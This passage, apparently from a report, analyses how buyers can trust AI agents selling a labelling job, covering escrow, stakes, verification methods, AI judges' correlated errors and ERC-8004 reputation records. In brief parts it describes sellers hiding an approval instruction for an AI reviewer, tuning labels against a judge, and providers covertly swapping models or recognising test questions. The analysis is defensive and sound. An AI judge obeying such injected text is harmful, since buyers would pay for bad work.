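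### Holds and chargebacks

Card payments handle larger purchases by separating the promise to pay from the payment. The buyer's bank approves the amount and sets it aside. The seller collects it later, often when the goods ship, and can refund it. If the seller doesn't deliver, the buyer can ask its bank for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, and the card network's rules determine who wins.

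Buyers have a limited time to ask, commonly about 120 days. Asking would help A if B sent nothing or if A soon noticed that the labels were bad, but it would help less if A found the errors six months later.

A should not be able to reverse the payment by itself, since it could then take back its money after every successful deal. Chargebacks suit digital work badly even when a bank decides them. A shop can ask for a pair of shoes back, but A could claim that good labels were bad, recover its $200 and keep a copy of the file. The bank would have little basis for judging whether B had misread the sarcastic reviews.

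Card fees also make two-cent purchases impractical, and the seller needs an account with a payment processor. In 2025, Coinbase and Shopify introduced the Commerce Payments Protocol, which carries out the same sequence of hold, collection and refund on a blockchain. A smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, holds the money, and the buyer can take it back if the hold expires. An operator decides when the seller has earned it.

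Mohammadkhani and colleagues build on this protocol for purchases such as flights and freelance work. They admit that the operator's signed record of delivery doesn't prove that the seller delivered anything, and that if the operator pays the seller too early, the buyer must rely on refunds and a period for objections. They work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in their version, and they haven't published measurements of a working system.

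### Escrow with a separate reviewer

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the payment until agreed conditions are met. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between agents on Ethereum. The buyer is the "client", the seller is the "provider", and an "evaluator" decides whether the work passes. The evaluator can be a person, an agent or another program.

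A's agent creates the job with a description, a reviewer and an expiry date. The job then moves through up to four of six states:

| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A has created the job | The firms agree on a price and A pays it into escrow, or A cancels |
| Funded | The program holds A's $200 | B submits its work, the reviewer rejects the job, or the job expires |
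| Submitted | B has recorded a hash of its file | The reviewer approves or rejects the work, or the job expires |
| Completed | The program has paid B, minus any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | The program has returned any money it held to A | Nothing |
| Expired | The program has returned the $200 to A | Nothing |

Once A has funded the job, it cannot withdraw the money before the expiry date, which protects B while it works. But after that date, anyone can trigger a refund to A, which B cannot appeal, even if B submitted good labels on time and the reviewer never looked at them.

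B can reduce this risk by finishing early. Mohammadkhani and colleagues address a similar problem by setting the seller's deadline before the buyer can claim a refund, leaving enough time to complete the payment. If the labelling job expires at noon on 31 October, the review takes a day and B allows an hour for the blockchain, B should submit by 11 a.m. on 30 October. Finishing early wouldn't help B if the reviewer never responded.

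The three payment methods treat silence very differently:

| Method | Who has the money during the work | Who decides on a refund | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 prepayment | B | B | B keeps the money |
| Card payment | The bank, then B once it collects | The banks, under the card network's rules | B keeps what it has collected |
| ERC-8183 escrow | The program | The reviewer, until the job expires | A can get the money back |

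The program holds the money but not the labels, since B records only a hash of its file. If B sends the file to A when it submits, A may end up with both the labels and a refund. B would be safer sending the file only to the reviewer, who passes it to A after approving it. The standard also lets A act as its own reviewer. A could then read the labels, reject them and get its $200 back, so a seller dealing with a stranger should refuse such a job.

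In the *ERC-8183* discussion forum, one participant asked why the client can't release the money itself, which would be faster and more private when nobody disputes the work. Under the draft, the client can release the money only if it is the reviewer, which also lets it reject the work. Letting the client approve but not reject the work would avoid this problem.

A job can also include a "hook", an extra program that A chooses when it creates the job. Hooks are useful for tasks such as checking bids, but a malicious hook could block approval until the job expires and A gets a refund. B should therefore check for one before starting work. The sample code published with the draft accepts only hooks that its administrator has approved.

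That code has its own weaknesses. It can pay the reviewer a fee, but only for approving work. At 5%, the reviewer would earn $10 for approving B's labels and nothing for rejecting them. Under the draft, A should confirm the expected price when it funds a job, but the sample code omits this check and lets B set the price. B could raise it to $250 at the last moment, and the program would take the money if A had authorised that much.

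The administrator can also replace the program, or raise the fees to as much as the entire payment on jobs that buyers have already funded. A company using the code could fix these problems. Until it does, A and B have to trust the administrator as well as the reviewer.

### How large a deposit makes honesty pay

Escrow makes cheating riskier because B can now lose its $200 payment. If the reviewer misses a lot of sham work, that risk may not be enough to deter B, so A could also ask B for a stake that B loses if its work fails. The core of ERC-8183 doesn't include a stake, but a hook could collect one.

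Let *S* be the stake in dollars, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches sham work, and *e* the chance that the reviewer wrongly fails honest work. If B's work passes, B receives $200 and gets its stake back. If it fails, B loses both. B's average profits are then:

- Honest work: 200 − 120 − *e*(200 + *S*) = 80 − *e*(200 + *S*)
- Sham work: 200 − 20 − *d*(200 + *S*) = 180 − *d*(200 + *S*)

Honest work is at least as profitable when

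(*d* − *e*)(200 + *S*) ≥ 100.

The right-hand side is the $100 that B saves by cheating. On the left, 200 + *S* is what B loses if its work fails, and *d* − *e* is how much more likely sham work is to fail than honest work.

| Chance of catching sham work (*d*) | Chance of failing honest work (*e*) | Smallest stake | B's average honest profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | None | $80 |
| 25% | 0% | $200 | $80 |
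| 25% | 5% | $300 | $55 |
| 10% | 0% | $800 | $80 |
| 10% | 5% | $1,800 | −$20 |

With these stakes, B does equally well either way, so A would want to ask for slightly more. If A paid in advance instead, B would risk only the stake, and the condition would be (*d* − *e*)*S* ≥ 100. Escrow therefore has the same effect as a $200 stake, but B doesn't have to put up the money.

Wrongly failing honest work makes cheating relatively more attractive, which requires a larger stake, and makes honest sellers lose that stake more often. In the last row, the deposit is large enough to remove the advantage of cheating, but an honest seller would lose money on average and decline the job. Whenever this job needs a stake, honest work can break even only if *d* is at least 2.25 times *e*, so the reviewer's accuracy matters more than the size of the deposit.

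B could pass some of this cost on to A. In the third row, B could keep its usual $80 profit by charging $225 and posting a stake of $275. A would then pay $25 extra because its reviewer sometimes fails good work.

B might also cheat on only part of the job. Faking a tenth of the labels would save it about $10. With a $200 stake and a reviewer who never fails honest work, a 2.5% chance of being caught would cancel that gain. But a few hundred bad labels among 10,000 may be much harder to find than a completely fake file, so a reviewer who usually catches fake files could still miss them.

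### Who can afford the deposit

Deposits can keep honest small sellers out of the market. With a $300 stake and $120 of costs, B needs $420 before it gets paid for the job. If it takes on 50 such jobs at once, it needs $21,000. Borrowing $300 for two weeks at 10% a year costs only about $1.15 in interest, but the difficulty for a new firm is finding someone willing to lend it the money.

A wrongful rejection also hurts a small seller more. It would cost B $420, the usual profit from more than five jobs. A firm with hundreds of customers can treat this as a normal expense, but a firm on its first job might not survive it. A well-funded cheat can easily afford the $300 deposit, so A learns little about B's skill or honesty from B's ability to post it. The deposit therefore works only if the reviewer is likely enough to catch bad work.

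### Bribing the reviewer

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is honest. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious reviewer can approve or reject any work. With a 25% chance of catching shams, a 5% chance of failing honest work and a $300 stake, B earns $55 on average from honest work. It would come out ahead if it could bribe the reviewer to approve a sham for less than $125.

A larger stake can make this worse. Once the reviewer has found the sham, B would pay up to $500 to change the verdict, because it would otherwise lose its payment and its stake. A, the buyer, may also have an incentive to bribe the reviewer. If A already has the labels, a false rejection gives it the work for free, plus another $300 if it receives the forfeited stake. Destroying the stake would remove that extra incentive, but A would then get none of it after a real failure.

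A contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum suggests that reviewers post their own stakes and that the system assign them partly at random, so that the client can't choose a friendly one. A stake deters corruption only if the reviewer's expected loss exceeds what it could gain. If a corrupt reviewer had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, deterring a $500 bribe would take a stake of more than $5,000. Somebody would also have to check the reviewer's decisions, which would add to the cost of a $200 job.

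Crapis and colleagues recommend such stakes, or reputation records from the ERC-8004 registries, for high-value jobs. But the registries were not ready for this in the first half of 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the feedback registry could not serve as a trust signal in its current form, and that the registry of independent checks was not in service on the main networks as of mid-May.

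### A $200 refund for a $2,000 loss

Even an honest reviewer may catch only a quarter of shams. When the reviewer misses one, the program pays B and returns B's stake, and A loses $2,000 by acting on the labels.

A could ask for a $2,000 stake to cover the damage. But if the reviewer wrongly fails 5% of honest work, an honest seller charging $200 would lose an average of $30 on the job. The stake would also go back to B as soon as the reviewer approved the labels, perhaps weeks before A noticed anything wrong. Locking it for six months would give A more time, but B would need far more capital to stay in business. For losses well above the price, A would probably do better with insurance or a contract it can enforce.

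## Independent review of the work delivered

Escrow and deposits deter a cheating seller only if somebody can tell good work from bad. How reliably a reviewer can do that depends largely on the kind of work.

Some work has a fixed test. If A had ordered a program that converts currencies, a reviewer could run it on amounts with known answers. A reviewer can repeat other work, such as running a stated AI model on stated inputs, and compare the results. If a job consists of many similar items, like B's 10,000 labels, the reviewer can check a sample. For a market report or a logo, the reviewer has to rely on judgement alone. Many jobs need a mixture of these methods. Software can confirm in a second that B's file has 10,000 rows with a permitted label in each, but somebody still has to decide whether a sarcastic review is negative.

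| Method | What the reviewer needs | What a pass shows | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | The work and a rule that software can apply | The work obeys the rule | Almost nothing | The seller writes to the rule |
| Re-execution | The program, inputs and settings | The program gives this output | As much as the original run | Harmless rounding differences look like cheating |
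| Trusted hardware | A signed report from the chip | A given program ran | Slightly slower computing | An attacker extracts the chip's key |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof and a fingerprint of the model | A given model produced this output | Tens of times the original computing | The output can be genuine and still wrong |
| AI judge | The work and the buyer's instructions | A model approves of the work | Little | The judge makes the same mistakes as the seller |
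| Human expert | The work and the buyer's instructions | A person approves of the work | Wages | Experts are slow and disagree with each other |

### Checking 20 labels out of 10,000

Suppose the reviewer draws 20 of the reviews at random, has an expert label them, and counts how often B's labels differ from the expert's. An honest seller mislabels 1% of reviews. A dishonest one fakes a tenth of its labels, all of which are wrong, and mislabels 1% of the rest, so 10.9% of its labels are wrong. The chance that all 20 labels match the expert's is about 82% (0.99²⁰) for the honest seller and about 10% (0.891²⁰) for the dishonest one.

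If one mismatch fails the job, the reviewer catches about 90% of such cheats but also rejects 18% of honest sellers. If it takes two, the reviewer catches about 66% of cheats and rejects only 2% of honest sellers. The looser rule is better here. With A's $200 in escrow, wrongful rejections would cost an honest B about $36 a job under the strict rule and about $3 under the looser one. Faking a tenth of the labels saves B only $10, so a 66% chance of losing $200 is more than enough to deter B.

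| Honest error rate | Labels tested | Mismatches that fail the job | Dishonest sellers caught | Honest sellers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 66% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | 99% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 92% | 61% |
| 10% | 200 | 28 | 97% | 4% |

The last two rows matter because 1% is optimistic for a question of opinion. If competent people disagree with the expert on one review in ten, a test of 20 labels rejects most honest sellers, and the reviewer needs about 200 to separate the two groups well. At 30 seconds a review and $25 an hour, an expert would cost about $4 for 20 labels and $42 for 200. Labeling all 10,000 reviews would cost over $2,000, ten times the price of the job.

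The example also assumes that fake labels are always wrong. If 70% of the reviews are positive and B marks every review it skips as positive, most of its fake labels will be right. The two-mismatch rule then catches only 18% of such sellers.

The reviewer should pick the sample after B has handed in its work. In an ERC-8183 escrow, B records a hash of its file when it submits, so it can't then correct the 20 labels the reviewer picks. Alternatively, A can hide reviews with known answers among the 10,000. These have to look ordinary, and A can't safely reuse them with a seller who might recognise them.

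Random samples often miss manipulation that affects only a few items. If a planted instruction changes the labels of 40 reviews of a single product, a random sample of 20 reviews has only about an 8% chance of including any of them. The reviewer could take a separate sample for each product that matters to A, at extra cost.

### Running the model again

B might have promised to label every review with a particular open model, one whose files anyone can download. A reviewer could then run that model on the same reviews and compare the labels. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what B would have to record for this check: the exact versions of the model and of the software that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the hardware and other software, the settings, and the full set of requests.

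Even a complete record doesn't guarantee the same output. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order a chip uses can depend on how many other requests it is handling. That small difference can change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that one. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services running two open models, with random word choice turned off. The replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

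*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that removes these differences, so that every honest run gives identical output. The job only has to be run again if there is a dispute, which anyone can then settle by checking whether the two outputs are equal. The guarantee holds only for runs on the same type of hardware. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that allows for the differences. The reviewer scores each token by comparing it with a trusted run, then judges whether harmless noise could explain the discrepancies. This is more flexible, but A and B could argue about how much discrepancy to allow.

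Rounding should matter less for one-word labels than for long texts, because it would change a label only when the model scored two labels almost equally. Both methods still require the reviewer to have the model, so neither works for models that their owners keep private.

### Letting the chip vouch for the program

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that blocks even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside. When B loads its labelling program and model there, the hardware computes a hash of them and signs it with a key that only the chip holds. This signed statement that a given program ran is called an attestation. A compares the hash with the one it expects, so B has to publish its software or let someone both firms trust inspect it.

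The protection adds fairly little delay. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model with and without it on an Nvidia H100, a chip for AI work. With one request at a time, the protection made output 15% slower. With 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates, output was only 3% slower, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They see adoption as the main barrier, since sellers need the right hardware and have to be willing to offer attestations.

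A no longer has to trust B to be honest about its software, but it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems of this kind. A seller with such a key could sign attestations for programs that never ran. A is therefore safer if B rents its machines from a large cloud company than if B keeps them in its own office.

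### Proving that a model produced the text

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. B first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). B then runs the model and computes a proof that those weights turned A's review into the label. A can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the run. Roughly, the software checks the calculation at a few random points, which would almost certainly expose a false result. If the proof is zero-knowledge, A also learns nothing about the weights.

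These proofs used to be impractically slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs 6.4 cents.

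If each review and its label take 150 tokens, the labelling job is 1.5 million tokens, or about 370 proofs. Producing them would cost B around $24 and take more than nine hours on one chip. B would also have to send A about 50 gigabytes of proofs, which A could check in roughly two hours on one processor core. This is expensive but possible for a job on which B makes $80.

Sable has two important limits. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them, from only some 54 jobs of this size, would leak a private model's weights. Sable also replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one correct result. In one test, this version's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and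 arithmetic.

Solberg compares Sable with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles a model with 400 billion weights and keeps them hidden. By default, a FlashProve proof checks just one token, and a reply that the seller cuts short still passes. That gap would be serious for a market report but may not matter for a label, which can be a single token.

Methods that need less computation also check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the seller commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The client can check them in about 12 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its commitments add about 1% to the running time of a 13-billion-weight model.

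### The right program can still do bad work

None of these techniques shows that the labels are right. The agreed model might misread sarcasm or follow a planted instruction, and the proof would still be valid. B could also cut each review off after ten words to save money. The proof would then cover the shortened text, and A would detect this only if it compared the proven inputs with the reviews it had sent.

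Proofs are more useful when combined with sampling. If A tests a model on 200 reviews and likes the results, a proof can show that the same model labelled the rest.

### Has the seller switched to a cheaper model?

A buyer without a proof can check the returned text for signs that the model was switched. B has just as much reason to check, because it may rent its model from another company, which could save money by secretly running a cheaper one.

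In 2025, Cai and colleagues found it hard to verify which model a provider was running. A provider can cut costs by quantising a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. Software trained to recognise models by their writing did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family and developer, and a hidden instruction could often change the answer. A statistical comparison of many replies detected some substitutions in larger models, but was useless when the provider substituted only 20% of requests. Providers could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

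Log-probabilities, the figures a model computes for how likely each token was, gave a much stronger signal. But the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and several of the surveyed providers didn't supply log-probabilities.

Tests from 2026 are much better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply by how unlikely it is under the advertised model, which the auditor runs on its own machine. It first adjusts for harmless settings that shift all the replies together, then counts the replies that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents in fees, it caught providers that were substituting 10% of replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. No honest service set off false alarms more than 6.9% of the time. However, it almost completely missed one substitute, a version of the same model's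 previous release, catching it only 7% of the time with typical user settings even when a quarter of the replies were fake.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) audit a service without needing a copy of the model. They ask obscure factual questions that the official version answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, and check whether the suspect service gives the same answers. This caught all 155 substitutions they tried among 16 commercial models, with no false alarms in 16 honest trials. In simulations, it detected 95% of providers that replaced 15% of requests. Once the questions were ready, even an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. However, a provider that could recognise the questions would defeat the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) offers another low-cost audit, which uses requests for random output to estimate what share of traffic a service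 sends elsewhere.

Real services fail these audits. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) across six platforms. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints at three popular unofficial resellers, and 11 endpoints failed an identity check. When the researchers tried the check on models they controlled, it wrongly failed honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At all three resellers, a service sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

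In 4 of those 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which doesn't look like cost-cutting. These resellers also operate outside the official channels, so the results are weak evidence of how often an established supplier would cheat. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a pass doesn't cover later requests.

A would struggle to use any of these tests on B directly. One-word labels provide very little text to test, and a labelling agent may refuse to answer questions about obscure facts. A also has less reason to care which model B uses if a sample shows that the labels are good.

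### AI judges and shared mistakes

An AI judge could read every review and check B's label for far less than a person would charge, but it may misread the same reviews that B's model misreads. If both take a sarcastic review at face value, their labels will match and the judge won't flag the error.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those built by different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at checking each other's work than their scores suggest.

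They also used one model's answers to mark the others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted mistakes it also made. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever it got the question wrong itself. For A, a weak judge could therefore pass poor labels and reject good ones.

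Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any of the three sets of questions. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

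Many of Kohli's questions also divide human readers, so the panel would probably do better on ordinary reviews. But *SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same dependence between judges in e-commerce labelling, which is closer to B's job. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family adds more than another from the same one. That panel still outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten at 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agree.

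AI judges may also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

AI judges' preference for their own output may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-and-text model it tested, and signs that Qwen models favour one another. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured their own family even when following a detailed scoring guide. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of data on AI bias towards AI, found no detectable preference for a model's own text.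 If judges favour model-written text in general, choosing a judge from another company would not help much.

Shared mistakes are probably the bigger problem for labels, because a single word has no style for a judge to favor. Self-preference matters more for reports and other long texts.

People's errors seem to overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for models. Paying a person to read everything would be too expensive, so A could have an AI judge check all 10,000 labels and an expert read those on which the judge and B disagree. The expert should also read a random sample of the rest, since any mistakes the judge and B share will be there.

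### Who picks the reviewer, and who pays

A reviewer that A selects may reject good work in the hope of getting more business from A, and one that B selects has the opposite incentive. The fee can add to the bias, as in ERC-8183's sample code, where reviewers earn it only if they approve the work.

Some of the best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For the factories in the trial, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a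 second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

A marketplace for agents could copy most of this. It could charge A and B equally for the review, choose the reviewer at random and pay the same fee for either verdict. Random choice works only if the marketplace controls who joins the pool of reviewers, since B could otherwise fill it with its own reviewers in a Sybil attack.

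A seller can also influence an AI reviewer without bribing anyone. B could hide in its file an instruction to approve the work, or run the same judge in advance and adjust the labels until they pass. For this job, ordinary code can remove hidden instructions by deleting anything that isn't a permitted label, but that wouldn't work for a written report. The marketplace can make it harder to adjust the labels to suit the judge by keeping its choice of judge secret until B has submitted.

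A lazy reviewer may also approve everything without looking, and if 98% of sellers are honest, that reviewer will be right 98% of the time. The marketplace can check for this by planting fake jobs with known answers. If 5% of jobs are planted, a reviewer who approves everything has a 92% chance of passing at least one of them in 50 jobs. Every label in the planted files should be faked, because even a careful reviewer who tests 20 labels will miss many sellers who faked only a tenth of theirs. The same test would catch 99% of files in which every label says "positive" and 30% of those labels are wrong.

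A reviewer who approves obviously fake work could lose its stake and future work. Gong suggests linking each verdict to the reviewer's identity and to its stake or credentials, so that others can inspect the record later. ERC-8004 includes a registry for such checks. This setup would cost too much for one $200 job, but a marketplace could spread the cost over thousands of jobs. An honest reviewer can still be wrong about a matter of opinion, and a firm that rejects the verdict may want an arbitrator.

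### Certificates issued before any deal

A could also look for a seller whose agent has passed an outside inspection. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the seller's controls, and outside testers try to make the agent fail, for instance by getting it to invent facts or misuse its tools. The standard calls for these tests at least every three months.

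A certificate of this kind would help A detect problems that a sample of labels can't reveal, such as B's agent leaking customers' data or being easily manipulated by prompt injection. It would provide little evidence of whether the agent can label sarcastic reviews, since the testers don't know what A will order. B would also normally choose and pay its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

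Updates are a bigger weakness. If B changes its model the day after a test, it could keep its certificate for nearly three months before anyone tests the new model. Testing after every update would prevent this, but a firm that adjusts its instructions weekly would need about 13 tests a quarter instead of one.

Trusted hardware could narrow the gap more cheaply. The certificate would list the hash of the program and model that the auditor tested, and A would accept B's work only with an attestation showing the same hash. Any change, even a harmless one, would break the match, so B and its auditor would need a quick way to approve small fixes. If B rents a private model from a company that doesn't offer attestations, the approach fails and A has to rely on its own tests of B's agent.

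## Reputation: records of past dealings and how they are faked

A certificate describes B's agent on the day of a test, and a reviewer judges a single file. A record of B's earlier jobs gives A evidence of how good B's work usually is, and it gives B something to lose. The threat of loss matters more in the labelling job, where B can gain $100 by cheating.

### When future business keeps a seller honest

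Suppose that after each job B has a chance *δ* of getting another on the same terms. Honest work earns $80 a job, so an honest B can expect 80/(1 − *δ*) in total. Suppose also that every sham becomes known and that nobody hires B afterwards. A sham then earns B $180 once, and honesty pays when

80/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 180,

which means a *δ* of at least 5/9. B needs only slightly better than an even chance of one more job.

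Real buyers miss a lot. If half of them notice a sham and half of those bother to report it, only a quarter of shams become known. B then weighs a certain gain of $100 against a one-in-four chance of losing its future business, and honesty pays only when *δ* is at least 5/6. If a share *p* of shams become known, the condition is

*δ* ≥ 100 / (100 + 80*p*).

Unfair bad ratings raise the threshold further, because B has less reason to protect a record that it may lose anyway. If careless or hostile buyers give honest work a bad rating 5% of the time, and this also ends B's trade, the threshold rises from 5/6 to about 0.90.

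A may never need another 10,000 labels, but the next customer can read what A wrote. A public record can therefore restrain a seller that expects to meet each buyer only once.

Reputation can't deter a seller that plans to close next week, whose *δ* is zero. It also works less well on large jobs. At a *δ* of 5/6, B's future business is worth $400 to it, so B would gain by cheating on any job where cheating saves more than $400, even if everybody found out. A seller can therefore profit by building a record on small jobs and then cheating on a large one.

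### What a new name has to cost

All this assumes that B keeps its name. If B can drop a bad record and return as a newcomer, being caught costs it only the price of a new identity. If a quarter of shams become known, a new identity has to cost about $400 to deter a sham that would gain B $100.

| Shams that become known | Chance of another job needed, if B can't change its name | Average run of jobs at that chance | Price a new identity needs, if B can |
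|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 2.25 | $100 |
| A quarter | 83% | 6 | $400 |
| A tenth | 93% | 13.5 | $1,000 |

The prices are based on the assumption that further business is nearly certain. They would have to be somewhat higher if B could wait until another customer turned up before buying its new identity.

A domain costs $10 a year and a new wallet is free, so the fees for starting over are far below $400. Buyers could instead penalize every newcomer. If new labellers could charge only $150 each for their first eight jobs, a fresh start would cost B $400 in lost income, but an honest new firm would lose the same amount.

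Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in their 2001 paper "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms". In their model, a large population meets in random pairs, some people leave and others arrive, anyone can take a new name for free, and people occasionally cheat by mistake. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation. Buyers' suspicion of newcomers is therefore a result of free names, and a friendlier culture wouldn't remove it.

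One remedy is an entry fee, which would let buyers trust newcomers at once but would keep out sellers who expect to earn little. Another is a free name that nobody can replace. A central body would issue one name per person, using encryption so that it knows who has a name but not which name they have.

The dues a newcomer pays may be quite small on an established marketplace. In a field experiment by Resnick and three co-authors, published in 2006, an experienced eBay dealer sold matched batches of old postcards under his established name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more under the established name. On a $200 job that would be about $16, so B would need about 25 jobs as a newcomer to lose $400.

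### ERC-8004 and its three registries

ERC-8004 is the main attempt to give agents a public record that no single company controls. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from an infrastructure company that serves the blockchains involved. It has three parts:

- **Identity.** Registering an agent creates a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it.
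- **Reputation.** Any wallet can post a rating of any agent. A rating consists of a number, up to two short tags saying what the number measures, and an optional link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment.
- **Validation.** An agent asks a named checker to examine a piece of work, and the checker replies with a score from 0 to 100.

The program behind the ratings bars only an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it. An owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating from there. The registry has no official overall score. It stores the ratings, and whoever reads them decides which ones to combine.

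The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, but the validation registry has not launched there. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks. In September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in trusted hardware, and that it was still missing from the official main-network release. So A can look up the feedback other wallets left about B, but it can't use the official registry to find out whether anyone checked B's work.

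### What the registries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is the most thorough study of these records. It covers everything users posted to the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. The figures below come from a revised version published in October.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
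| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Typical cost of lifting an agent's score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents declare a service in a valid file, and a declared service may not be any good. One template for an AI trading agent accounts for 49,187 registrations, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

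The ratings have no common scale. Developers wanted to record many different things, so the standard allows almost any number, and the tags have no fixed meaning. On Ethereum, some people who used the tag "review" rated agents out of 5 and others out of 100. The tag "reachable" should mean yes or no, but its values run from 0 to 65. On Base, most of the numbers above 100 are revenue figures, so a program that averaged all of B's ratings could be mixing review scores with dollar amounts.

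An unlimited scale also lets one reviewer set an agent's average to almost anything. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the single extra rating that moves the average to a target *τ* is

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*.

Suppose B has 20 ratings averaging 90. A rival can bring the average down to 10 by posting one rating of 21 × 10 − 20 × 90 = −1,590, which cuts the total from 1,800 to 210 across 21 ratings. Additional honest ratings don't help much, because the attacker can post a larger negative number. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to about zero.

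For the typical agent, one top rating was enough to lift the average past 90, the level that the study treats as trusted. Faking one costs a network fee of a few cents on Ethereum and a fraction of a cent elsewhere. On Base, the typical agent with payments that the researchers could trace had received only about 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of the fake rating but still very little to steal. The study doesn't show that fake ratings led any buyer to lose money.

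### How the study identified fake reviewers

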